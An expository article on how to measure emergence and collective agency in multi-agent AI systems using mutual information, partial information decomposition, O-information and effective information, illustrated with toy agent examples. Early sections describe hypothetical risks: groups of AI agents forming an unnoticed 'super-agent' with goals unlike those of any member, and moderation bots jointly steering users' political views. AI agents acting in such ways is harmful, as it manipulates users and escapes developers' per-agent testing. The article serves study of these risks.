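# Measuring emergence and agency at the level of a multi-agent system

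## What it means for a group of AI agents to act as one

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that act in a shared setting, with or without direct communication. Examples include trading programs on one exchange and language-model agents that divide up a software project and pass each other files. An agent here is a system that responds to its surroundings and whose actions an observer can predict by assuming it pursues a goal. Most descriptions of a multi-agent system treat each agent separately, but an observer may sometimes predict the group's behavior better by treating it as one agent with one goal. Such a group is a collective agent. Researchers in information theory, causal modelling and the philosophy of agency have proposed ways to tell from data which description fits, but their methods do not all measure the same thing.

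A termite colony can build a mound, though no single termite can. Crediting the colony with the goal of having a mound also predicts much of its behaviour, while crediting a single termite with that goal doesn't help predict its movements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses this example to distinguish capabilities that only the group has from goals that only the group has. Three narrow AI systems, one each for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals, could together run a cycle of design and testing that yields dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of any one of them. This new capability would not require a new goal. For a group-level goal, the report gives the example of moderation bots on a social network that each only raise engagement or filter unwanted posts, but together could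 push users' political views steadily in one direction.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, warn that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member. A developer who tests the members one at a time could miss it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) records no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) lists emergent collective agency among the risks of deploying agents across organisations, and cites experiments on populations of language models in support. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, count group agents, such as fully automated corporations, among the plausible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They think such a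 group could also grow out of market dealings among AI services, without anyone designing it.

Emergence is a much broader concept than agency. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it and the parts do not. Water, for example, is wet although no single molecule is. Deadlock, in which the group stops because every agent is waiting for another to move first, fits this definition because the standstill is a property of the group and not of any one agent. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that deadlock can happen in a large system even when each agent is safe by itself. But supposing that the group wants to stand still doesn't improve predictions of its behavior, so showing that a group has emergent properties doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

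### Agency as successful prediction

The standard of prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take the "intentional stance" towards a system is to assume that it has beliefs and goals, and to predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. For example, if someone wants tea and believes that there is tea in the kitchen, we can predict that they will walk to the kitchen without knowing anything about their neurons. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) quotes Dennett's criterion that an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance. A volcano doesn't meet this criterion, because we can predict its behaviour better with physics than by assuming it has desires. Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same behavioural test to groups.

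Firms and states pass this test. List points out that economists model firms as rational maximisers of profit, and that scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment fail, because treating them as a single agent makes nothing about them clearer. List also excludes many cases that look like teamwork, such as workers striking or villagers cooperating to provide a public good. In these cases the individuals remain the agents, even though they bring about a joint result and may share intentions. A group agent does not need internal harmony, since a company whose directors quarrel can still behave predictably as one competitor.

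Anything can pass this test, even a heap of sand, if it is credited with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, because whatever it does then counts as the best way to pursue that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that such a goal yields no false predictions only because it yields none with any content, and they call something a non-trivial agent only if its way of acting changes when its circumstances change. A useful goal has to rule out something that the group might otherwise have done. The description of the group as one agent must also be compared with a description of its members as separate agents with their own goals. If the second description predicts the joint behaviour just as well and is no more complicated, positing a collective agent adds nothing.

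Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 book *Group Agency* is the standard philosophical treatment, set three conditions for agency, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes as necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are; it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. In a company, these states might be found in its accounts, its adopted plans and the procedures that connect them to decisions. List takes success in predicting a group as an agent to be good evidence that it meets the conditions, but meeting them is what makes it an agent. Two groups could therefore behave alike even if only one is an agent. Most of the measures that researchers have applied to groups use behaviour alone, so on this view they can provide evidence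 of group agency but can't establish it.

Some philosophers deny that groups have intentions in the full sense. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews Velasquez's argument that only individual persons do, because only they have conscious minds for intentions to reside in, and that groups have intentions only "as if". This distinction matters a great deal for blame. But as-if intentions that predict well are enough for someone who wants to know what a group of AI agents will do next. The behavioural standard is also practical, because an outsider can apply it without first agreeing on a theory of mind.

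A purely behavioural definition also admits only systems with a certain unity of purpose, because a group that undoes in the afternoon what it did in the morning is hard to predict from any single goal. Accounts that rest on real internal representations don't guarantee this unity. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that a system may hold genuine representations of several goals and still act in ways that defeat them all, and would add mechanisms for coherence as a separate requirement. This kind of conflict is easy to imagine in a group, where different members may hold the conflicting goals.

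### Dependence, boundaries and goals

Researchers have proposed three properties to measure when studying collective agency. The first is dependence among the parts, meaning how strongly one agent's behaviour is statistically related to that of the others. The second is the boundary of the unit, which determines which agents belong to it and where its environment begins. The third is the pursuit of a goal by the group as a whole.

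Mutual dependence, a clear boundary and a common goal do not always occur together. Two chess players depend heavily on each other, since every move answers the last one, and the pair has a clear boundary, but they are not trying to achieve anything as a pair. Two rescuers who split a forest between them and search their halves out of contact have a common goal, but their movements during the search may show no dependence.

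Boundaries are harder to find in AI systems than in a chess game. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives the example of autonomous vehicles forming platoons that cars join and leave as they drive, so the membership of the unit changes while it operates. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) find little guidance on when to assess an artificial system as individuals and when as a collective, even though assessing single drones reveals little about what the swarm can do. There is also a dispute about what should set the boundary. On the enactivist view, which grounds agency in the organisation of living things, a system has to set its own; Fourie contrasts this with a boundary that an observer defines. A method that searches data for the best dividing line yields only an observer-defined boundary.

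### Entropy and mutual information

Dependence has the best-developed mathematics, and most of it rests on two quantities from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question is enough to find out how it landed. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the outcome is uncertain but guessing heads will usually be right. Two separate fair coins have four equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 2 bits.

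Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $H(X,Y)$ for the entropy of the pair,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

For two separate fair coins, this comes to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. For the upper and lower faces of a single coin, each face has 1 bit of entropy, but the pair has only two possible states, so the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The faces always differ, but this does not lower the score, because perfect disagreement is as informative as perfect agreement. Most real cases lie in between. If a friend watches a fair toss and reports it correctly nine times in ten, her report provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

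The formula is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, so the coin also carries 0.53 bits about the report, even though causation runs only from the toss to the report. Two thermometers on the same wall have high mutual information but do not influence each other.

### Three groups of two agents

Three groups of two agents make these ideas easier to check by hand. Each agent shows 0 or 1 in every round. An observer watches each group over many runs, and every run starts from a random pair of values.

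| Group | Rule for the next round | Agent 1 and agent 2 in the same round | Agent 1 now and the next pair | Both agents now and the next pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDEPENDENT | Both toss fresh coins | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| COPYING | Both show what agent 1 showed last round | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| PARITY | Both toss coins, subject to their sum staying even, or odd, as it was before | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

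The last three columns give mutual information for any round after the first. In the first round, the two agents of COPYING are still unrelated, and agent 2's value does not help predict what comes next.

In PARITY, if the present pair is 00, the next pair is 00 or 11 with equal chance; if it is 01, the next pair is 01 or 10. Over many runs all four pairs are equally common, so the next pair has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the present pair leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit, so the mutual information between the present and next pairs is 1 bit. But either agent's present bit alone gives no information about the next pair, because it is equally compatible with an even or an odd sum. Information that two sources carry only jointly is called synergy.

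The results in the table depend on measuring over many runs. Within a single run of PARITY, the two agents either always match or always differ, so their mutual information in one round is 1 bit rather than 0. Within a single run of COPYING, nothing changes after the start, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and the score is 0. An observer with one long recording of each group would therefore call the agents of PARITY dependent and those of COPYING unrelated, the reverse of what the table shows.

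### Micro states, macro states and coarse-graining

The micro description of a group is the state of every member. For two agents that are each in state 0 or 1, it is 00, 01, 10 or 11. A macro description is a summary that an observer computes from those states, and the rule that maps many micro states to one macro state is called a coarse-graining. For example, counting the 1s merges 01 and 10. With ten agents, this rule reduces 1,024 micro states to 11 macro states. Recording only whether the sum is even or odd is a coarser rule.

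What an observer can see depends on the rule that defines the macro state. Under the even-or-odd rule, PARITY looks perfectly orderly because the macro state never changes within a run and carries 1 bit about its own next value. Under the same rule, COPYING appears to have no structure because every sum after the start is even, and a constant carries no information. If the macro state is instead whatever agent 1 shows, it carries 1 bit about its next value in COPYING but is as random as a series of coin tosses in PARITY.

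The observer computes the macro state by coarse-graining the micro state, so the macro state cannot carry more information about the future than the complete micro state does. Anyone who claims that a macro description outdoes the micro one must therefore mean something narrower. They may be comparing the macro state with each part taken alone, as with the even-or-odd rule in PARITY, or their claim may depend on setting the states by hand instead of recording them as they occur.

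### Observation and intervention

Observing a group means recording what it does, while intervening means setting some part of it from outside and seeing what follows. In COPYING, after the starting round, either agent's value predicts the whole next pair with certainty, so observation doesn't distinguish the agents' roles. Intervention does. If agent 2 is forced to show the opposite value for one round, both agents show what agent 1 showed in the next round. If agent 1 is forced instead, both agents follow the change for the rest of the run. On this evidence, COPYING is effectively one agent, agent 1, whose values agent 2 repeats.

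Claims about goals depend on interventions even more than claims about influence do. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every notion of goal-directedness involves a claim about what a system would have done in different circumstances. Researchers who run their own AI agents can often test such a claim directly by restarting a group with one message or member changed. Outsiders may not have that option. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cautions that measures of emergence may require information about deployed agents that neither third parties nor rival providers can get.

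Intervening on PARITY shows that its two agents are not jointly aiming to keep their sum even, though a recording of a run with even sums could suggest that they are. Flipping one agent's value makes the sum odd, and it stays odd from then on. A pair that aimed at even sums would restore them, as a thermostat runs the heating in a cooled room until the old temperature returns. One can still credit the pair with the goal of preserving whatever parity it had last, but that goal only restates the rule and adds no predictions.

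## Synergy and the decomposition of shared information

In both COPYING and PARITY, the agents' present values together carry 1 bit about the next pair, but an observer can get that bit from either agent in COPYING and needs both in PARITY. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. Either letter is enough if both contain the same unencrypted message, but the recipient needs both if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it.

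Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition (PID) to separate such cases. PID divides the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant information (carried by each source), unique information (carried by one source alone), and synergistic information (carried only by the sources jointly). Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. If they are right, a claim of emergence is no more reliable than the measurement of synergy behind it.

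### Three equations and four unknowns

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the present values of two agents, and let the target $Y$ be their next pair of values, taken as one variable with four possible outcomes. Write $R$ for redundant information, $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the unique information of each agent, and $S$ for synergy. Then

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

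An observer can calculate the three quantities on the left from data, but there are four unknowns on the right. Subtracting both single-agent equations from the joint one leaves

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = S - R,$$

so the data settle only the difference between synergy and redundancy. Anyone can add a tenth of a bit to $R$, add a tenth to $S$ and take a tenth from each unique term, and all three equations will still hold. A definition of redundancy supplies the missing value, and the other terms follow by subtraction.

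Researchers had long used the difference $S - R$ by itself, calling it interaction information. To show how it can mislead, Williams and Beer constructed a case in which half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, as they define them, cancel to give zero.

The equations do say more if none of the four terms can be negative. Redundancy then can't be less than zero or more than the less informative agent carries, so synergy has to lie in the range

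$$\max\big(0,\; I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y)\big) \;\le\; S \;\le\; I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \max\big(I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\big).$$

For the three example groups, after the first round, this range shrinks to a single value:

| Group | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both agents | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDEPENDENT | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
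| COPYING | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| PARITY | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In COPYING, synergy cannot exceed 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so the one bit must be redundant. In PARITY, neither agent alone carries any of the information, so the whole bit is synergy. Every definition of redundancy that avoids negative terms must give the same decomposition for these three groups.

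### Two definitions of redundancy

Most groups leave the range open, and then the definition matters. Williams and Beer start from how much a source $X$ tells about one particular outcome $y$:

$$I(Y{=}y;X) = \sum_x p(x \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

This is large if, whenever $y$ happens, the source had made $y$ look much more likely than before. Their measure of redundancy, $I_{\min}$, takes the less informative source for each outcome and then averages over outcomes:

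$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i).$$

Minimum mutual information (MMI), which Barrett introduced for variables with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, is simpler. It compares the two sources only once, on their overall averages:

$$R_{\mathrm{MMI}} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

The two definitions disagree on one of Williams and Beer's examples, which works like a machine with two warning lights. The machine is equally likely to be sound, have a fuel fault or have an electrical fault. One light comes on only for a fuel fault, and the other only for an electrical fault. Each light carries 0.92 bits of information about the machine's state, and together they carry 1.58 bits.

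When there is a fuel fault, the fuel light is on, which raises the probability of that fault from one third to certainty and provides 1.58 bits of information. The electrical light is off, which rules out only an electrical fault, so it raises the probability of a fuel fault from one third to one half and provides 0.58 bits. The smaller amount is 0.58 bits in all three states of the machine, so $I_{\min}$ is 0.58 bits. MMI is 0.92 bits because each light provides that much on average. Synergy is 0.33 bits with $I_{\min}$ and twice that, 0.67 bits, with MMI.

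### Synergy between agents that never interact

A fourth group, STEADY, raises a more serious problem. Each agent starts with a random value and shows it in every round, whatever the other agent does. Each carries 1 bit about the next pair, and together they carry 2. Under either $I_{\min}$ or MMI, STEADY has 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, even though each agent seems to carry one unique bit about its own next value.

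This happens because both definitions compare amounts of information without regard to what the information is about. Learning either agent's value raises the probability of the next pair from one quarter to one half, so the amounts are equal for every outcome. As Liardi and colleagues recount, Harder and colleagues made this objection soon after PID appeared. They proposed an identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two sources when the target is just a copy of them. In STEADY that mutual information is 0 bits, which leaves 2 bits of unique information and no synergy. The property also applies to the warning lights, because the state of the machine and the state of the two lights determine each other.

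| Definition | Redundancy, warning lights | Synergy, warning lights | Redundancy, STEADY | Synergy, STEADY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\min}$ | 0.58 bits | 0.33 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| MMI | 0.92 bits | 0.67 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any with the identity property | 0.25 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Riedl and Rosas describe a test of emergence that measures the synergy in each pair of agents' information about their joint next state. STEADY would pass this test under either MMI or $I_{\min}$, and any agent with a memory resembles STEADY's agents to some degree. Riedl's experiment on groups of language-model agents used both definitions, so agreement between them is less reassuring than the experiment's separate check, which accounted for each agent's memory.

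In one sense, however, STEADY does have 1 bit of synergy. Whether the sum of its values is even or odd never changes, and neither agent's value alone reveals which it is. Riedl and Rosas describe a definition from research on data privacy, in which synergy is the most information that can be disclosed about the target without disclosing any about any single source. Disclosing that the sum in STEADY is even reveals nothing about either agent's value but provides 1 bit about the next pair, so this definition also yields 1 bit. Accepting it means accepting that a group can have synergy about its future even if its members don't interact.

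### Why the definitions conflict

Williams and Beer required that any measure of redundancy equal the source's mutual information with the target when there is only one source, not depend on the order of the sources, and never increase when a source is added. Others added conditions that seem just as reasonable, such as the identity property, the absence of negative terms, and invariance to renaming the outcomes.

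Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that no measure satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property without producing negative terms. In a counterexample with three agents, two toss fair coins, and the third shows 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. The target is the values of all three. Any two agents are independent, and their values determine the third, so the target is equivalent to a copy of any two agents' values. By the identity property, no two agents share any redundant information about the target. Each agent carries 1 bit about the target, and since nothing overlaps, their contributions add up to 3 bits. But the target has only 2 bits of entropy, so some other term must be negative.

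One option is to question the identity property. If we rename the four possible next pairs of STEADY from 00, 01, 10 and 11 to A, B, C and D, the target no longer looks like two separate parts. Seeing that agent 1 shows 0 rules out C and D, and seeing that agent 2 shows 0 rules out B and D, so both observations rule out D. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, build on such shared exclusions, which make redundancy between independent sources seem less odd. They also accept negative terms and interpret them as misinformation. Chicharro prefers to give up renaming, arguing that it matters what the parts of the target stand for.

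Another conflict arises with only two agents. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which lets an observer add up information about a target one part at a time. Liardi and colleagues prove that redundancy can't obey such a rule if it satisfies Williams and Beer's three axioms. In STEADY, suppose an observer first learns whether the next pair's sum is even. Neither agent alone carries information about that, so this step adds no redundancy. Once the observer knows the sum is even, the agents' values must match, and either agent supplies the remaining bit, so the total redundancy is 1 bit. If the observer instead learns agent 1's next value first, agent 2 carries no information about it, and agent 1 adds nothing afterwards, so the total is 0 bits. If an analyst studies a joint next state piece by piece, the result can therefore depend on the order. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID)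 extends PID to the joint future of several parts, but an analyst must also choose a definition of redundancy to use it.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 definitions. BROJA, the one that satisfies the most conditions, defines unique information based on whether a source would help someone make better decisions. It works only for two sources.

Riedl and Rosas accept that the conditions conflict and that no definition is best for every purpose. But they say that many definitions have agreed in practical cases, and that researchers should choose one to suit their data and their question. Liardi and colleagues offer some guidance. Someone who thinks that independent agents should have no redundancy about their joint future can rule out both $I_{\min}$ and MMI. Someone with few, noisy observations needs a definition under which small errors in the probabilities change the result only slightly.

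The best-established agreement between definitions covers only two Gaussian sources and a one-dimensional Gaussian target, for which $I_{\min}$, MMI, BROJA and Harder and colleagues' measure all give the same answer. The joint next state of two agents has more than one dimension, so this result doesn't cover it. A researcher with no strong reason to prefer one definition can report the whole range of possible synergy, of which MMI always gives the top. If the bottom is above zero, as in PARITY, every definition without negative terms will find synergy.

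### More than two agents

PID has four terms with two sources, 18 with three and 166 with four. The number grows this fast because a term can combine redundancy and synergy. With three agents, for example, one term is the information that an observer could get either from agent 1 alone or from agents 2 and 3 together. Every such list of alternatives has its own term, as long as no alternative contains another. Williams and Beer note that eight sources produce more than 5 × 10²² terms. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full calculation is intractable for six or more sources.

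The most common way around this problem is to decompose every pair or triplet of agents and take the average or median, but this misses dependence among larger groups. If three agents toss coins constrained only so that their total is always even or always odd, as in PARITY, every pair scores zero because the third coin can produce the required total whatever the other two show. Other researchers use reduced decompositions that merge many terms into one. For instance, if information is sorted only by how many agents an observer must combine to get it, the number of terms grows linearly with the number of agents.

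A third approach gives up the separate terms and calculates only the balance between redundancy and synergy. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced the O-information for this purpose. For $n$ variables,

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ means all the variables except $X_j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For three agents that all show the same coin toss, the joint entropy is 1 bit, and so is the entropy of any one or two of them, so $\Omega$ = 1 + 0 = 1. For two coin tosses and a third agent that shows whether they differ, the joint entropy is 2 bits, each agent has 1 bit and each pair has 2, so $\Omega$ = 2 − 3 = −1. In general, $n$ binary variables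 reach the maximum of $n-2$ when all are copies and the minimum of $2-n$ when one is the parity of all the others.

The O-information needs no definition of redundancy, and for ten agents it takes only 21 entropies, though estimates from short recordings can be biased. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) describes it as giving up the fine structure of PID in exchange for scalability. It also behaved sensibly when Rosas and colleagues simulated five interacting binary units. $\Omega$ stayed close to zero when the units interacted only in pairs, and became more negative as the researchers added interactions among larger sets.

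$\Omega$ is always zero for two variables, so applying it to the example groups requires including the next pair as a third variable. It then equals $R - S$, which is +1 for COPYING, −1 for PARITY and 0 for both INDEPENDENT and STEADY. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) points out that a score of zero can mean either that all effects are weak or that strong ones cancel. For example, a group of three copying agents and a separate parity trio would score 1 − 1 = 0. Calculating $\Omega$ for smaller sets of agents would reveal the two trios.

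In *Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information* (2020), Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues adapted the measure to information about a system's future. In recordings of neurons, they found synergistic groups that included cells earlier work had classed as carrying little relevant information individually, so an analyst who screened cells one at a time would have discarded them.

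### Robust redundancy and fragile synergy

Redundancy protects a group's information against failures. If an observer can see only one agent, that agent still carries the whole bit in COPYING but carries no information in PARITY. Reading errors also lose more information in PARITY. If the observer reads each agent's present value correctly nine times in ten, the two readings carry 0.74 bits about the next pair in COPYING but only 0.32 bits in PARITY, because misreading just one agent changes whether the sum appears even or odd.

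This protection reduces how much information the agents can express. Ten binary agents that all copy one value have only two possible joint states and can express 1 bit, while ten that are free except that their sum must stay even have 512 and can express 9 bits. Riedl and Rosas add that synergy requires members to differ, since perfectly synchronised clones can only repeat each other. Running several copies of a model that all respond identically may make a system more reliable, but it can't produce synergy.

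Experiments on language models provide some support for this trade-off. Riedl and Rosas report that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how synergistic or redundant they were with other heads. Switching off the more synergistic heads disproportionately damaged performance on complex tasks. This fits the idea that synergy is fragile, but the ranking relied on MMI and on pairs of heads, and the synergistic heads may just contribute more to the model's performance. Disturbance also doesn't always weaken synergy first. Orio, Mediano and Rosas found that noise in a system's own dynamics can strengthen dependence among many parts.

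## Causal emergence measured by effective information

A macro state computed from recorded micro states can't carry more information about the future than those micro states do. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, get around this limit by setting a system's states instead of recording them. When an experimenter sets the micro states and the macro states separately, the macro states can carry more information about the future, which they call causal emergence. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) quotes Hoel calling it "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real". If he is right, describing a group as one agent could be more than a convenient shorthand.

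*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) motivates the idea with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading. The exact state of every air particle in the room would be enough to predict the reading but wasn't necessary for it, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same one.

### Effective information

A transition matrix has one row for each present state of a system, and the row lists the probability of every possible next state. To measure effective information (EI), an experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and observes what follows. EI is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter set and the next state. With $p_i$ for row $i$ and $\bar p$ for the average of all the rows,

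$$EI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before we know which state the experimenter set, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know. EI is at its maximum of $\log_2 n$ bits when every state leads with certainty to a different next state. It is zero when all the rows are the same, because the state the experimenter sets then has no effect on the next state.

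EI can fall short of its maximum because of noise, when one state has several possible successors, or because of convergence, when several states lead to the same successor. Hoel and colleagues measure these with two coefficients:

$$\text{determinism} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 n}, \qquad \text{degeneracy} = 1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log_2 n}.$$

Determinism minus degeneracy is the system's effectiveness, which lies between 0 and 1, and

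$$EI = \log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy}).$$

Effective information (EI) depends on size as well as effectiveness. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) compares a light switch with a dial that has 256 positions, each producing a different brightness. Both are perfectly effective, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial has 8. Merging states always reduces size, so a macro description has more EI than the micro description only if its effectiveness rises by a larger factor than its size falls.

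### Three states that mix and one that stays

Suppose two agents lock as soon as both show 1, and otherwise move at random among the other three pairs. An experimenter who knows the rule can write down the whole matrix:

| Present pair | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

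The average row gives each pair a probability of one quarter, so its entropy is 2 bits. The first three rows each have an entropy of 1.58 bits and the last has 0, so the average is 1.19 bits. EI is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. Degeneracy is zero, so all the loss comes from noise.

We can merge 00, 01 and 10 into one macro state, "unlocked", and call 11 "locked". To set the group to "unlocked", the experimenter picks one of its three pairs at random. Each macro state always leads to itself, so the macro description has an EI of 1 bit, and the causal emergence is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

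Hoel shows that as more states mix, EI at the micro level falls towards zero while EI at the macro level stays at 1 bit, so the gain grows. For example, if ten agents stayed fixed once all of them showed 1, and otherwise jumped at random among the other 1,023 joint states, EI would be about 0.01 bits at the micro level and 1 bit at the macro level.

Causal emergence doesn't require noise. Hoel describes a network of six AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs were 1 in the previous step. The network is deterministic, but so many of its 64 states lead to the same successors that its EI is only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. The best macro description has an EI of 3 bits.

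In PARITY, all four pairs are already equally common over many runs, so EI equals the 1 bit of information that the present pair gives about the next. Merging the pairs by whether their sum is even or odd doubles effectiveness from 0.5 to 1 but halves size, so EI stays at 1 bit. No other way of merging the pairs gives more than 1 bit. PARITY therefore has no causal emergence by this measure, even though all of its agents' information about the next pair is synergistic.

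### How often the experimenter sets each state

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to how EI is compared between the micro and macro levels. In his example, seven of eight states lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. Merging the seven raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. He attributes the whole gain to "normalization", because the experimenter sets the system to the eighth state one time in eight at the micro level but half the time at the macro level.

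The same thing happens in the four-state example. Setting all four pairs equally often locks the group a quarter of the time, while setting the two macro states equally often locks it half the time. If the experimenter locked the group only a quarter of the time at the macro level, the macro description would have 0.81 bits, the same as the micro description. The micro description would have 1 bit if the experimenter set 11 half the time. The macro description's extra 0.19 bits therefore come from changing how often the experimenter sets 11.

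Aaronson thinks the macro frequencies should follow from the micro ones. If they do, the limit on recorded states also applies here, and the micro description can never do worse than the macro one.

Hoel replies that each level needs its own interventions. For example, someone testing whether a switch controls a bulb tries "up" and "down" equally often, without weighting them by the number of atoms involved. Hoel also compares a system to a noisy telephone line, on which a sender does better by using only signals the receiver can tell apart. Similarly, a macro description picks out interventions with distinguishable effects.

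This is a good answer if the question is how well someone could control the group by choosing between "locked" and "unlocked". But it doesn't make the macro description better at predicting what the group will do when left alone. Aaronson and Hoel could make the same forecasts from the same matrix. A gain in EI is therefore weak evidence that a group is an agent under the behavioural standard, which depends on successful prediction.

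### Causal contributions at many scales

*Causal Emergence 2.0* removes size from the comparison. Hoel merges states step by step and credits each step with its gain in effectiveness, instead of looking for the description with the most EI. In an eight-state system made of two blocks, where states lead only to states in the same block, EI shows no emergence but the new measure does. The gain shrinks as he makes each state more likely to repeat itself, and vanishes once no state ever changes.

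PARITY has the same structure with blocks of two. Its effectiveness is 0.50 with all four pairs separate, 0.58 after merging 00 with 11, and 1 after also merging 01 with 10. The first merger adds 0.08 and the second 0.42, for a total causal emergence of 0.50. Hoel also measures how evenly a system's gains are spread over the steps and calls this emergent complexity. PARITY is "top-heavy" in his terms because most of the gain comes from the last step.

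This result depends on the order of the mergers, since merging 01 with 10 first would give the 0.08 to a different scale. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) avoid this by considering every possible scale at once. They credit each scale only with how much its effectiveness exceeds that of the most effective finer scale that can be merged to produce it. Four pairs can be grouped in 15 ways, and in PARITY only four of these contribute anything. The four separate pairs contribute 0.50, the two groupings with a single merger contribute 0.08 each, and the even-or-odd grouping contributes 0.42. These add up to 1.08, although effectiveness can't exceed 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions don't generally sum to the total.

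Often only a few scales contribute. In a five-state system with one source, a cycle of two states and two end points, Jansma and Hoel found that five of the 52 possible scales contributed, and that the scale separating the source, cycle and end points contributed the most. In other systems, which they built from cycles, only one of 877 scales contributed. A designer can therefore put emergence at a chosen scale without giving the system any goal.

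The new measure also overcomes part of Aaronson's objection. In PARITY, setting the four pairs equally often also sets even and odd sums equally often. The frequencies at the two levels therefore agree, but effectiveness still rises from 0.50 to 1. In the four-state example, effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 0.81 even if the group is locked only a quarter of the time at both levels. Hoel also shows that the gain in his block system remains when he uses the observed frequencies at both levels.

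The macro description of PARITY carries the same 1 bit as the micro description. It is more effective because it omits a second bit of detail that doesn't affect what happens next. Aaronson's point that merging states adds no predictive information still holds.

### Scores that ignore the agents

Applying both versions to the example groups reveals a different problem. The second column of the table gives the rule used to merge each group's states.

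| Group | Merged by | EI before | EI after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDEPENDENT | Even or odd sum | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| COPYING | Agent 1's value | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.50 | 1 |
| PARITY | Even or odd sum | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.50 | 1 |
| STEADY | Even or odd sum | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Four-state example | Locked or unlocked | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.41 | 1 |

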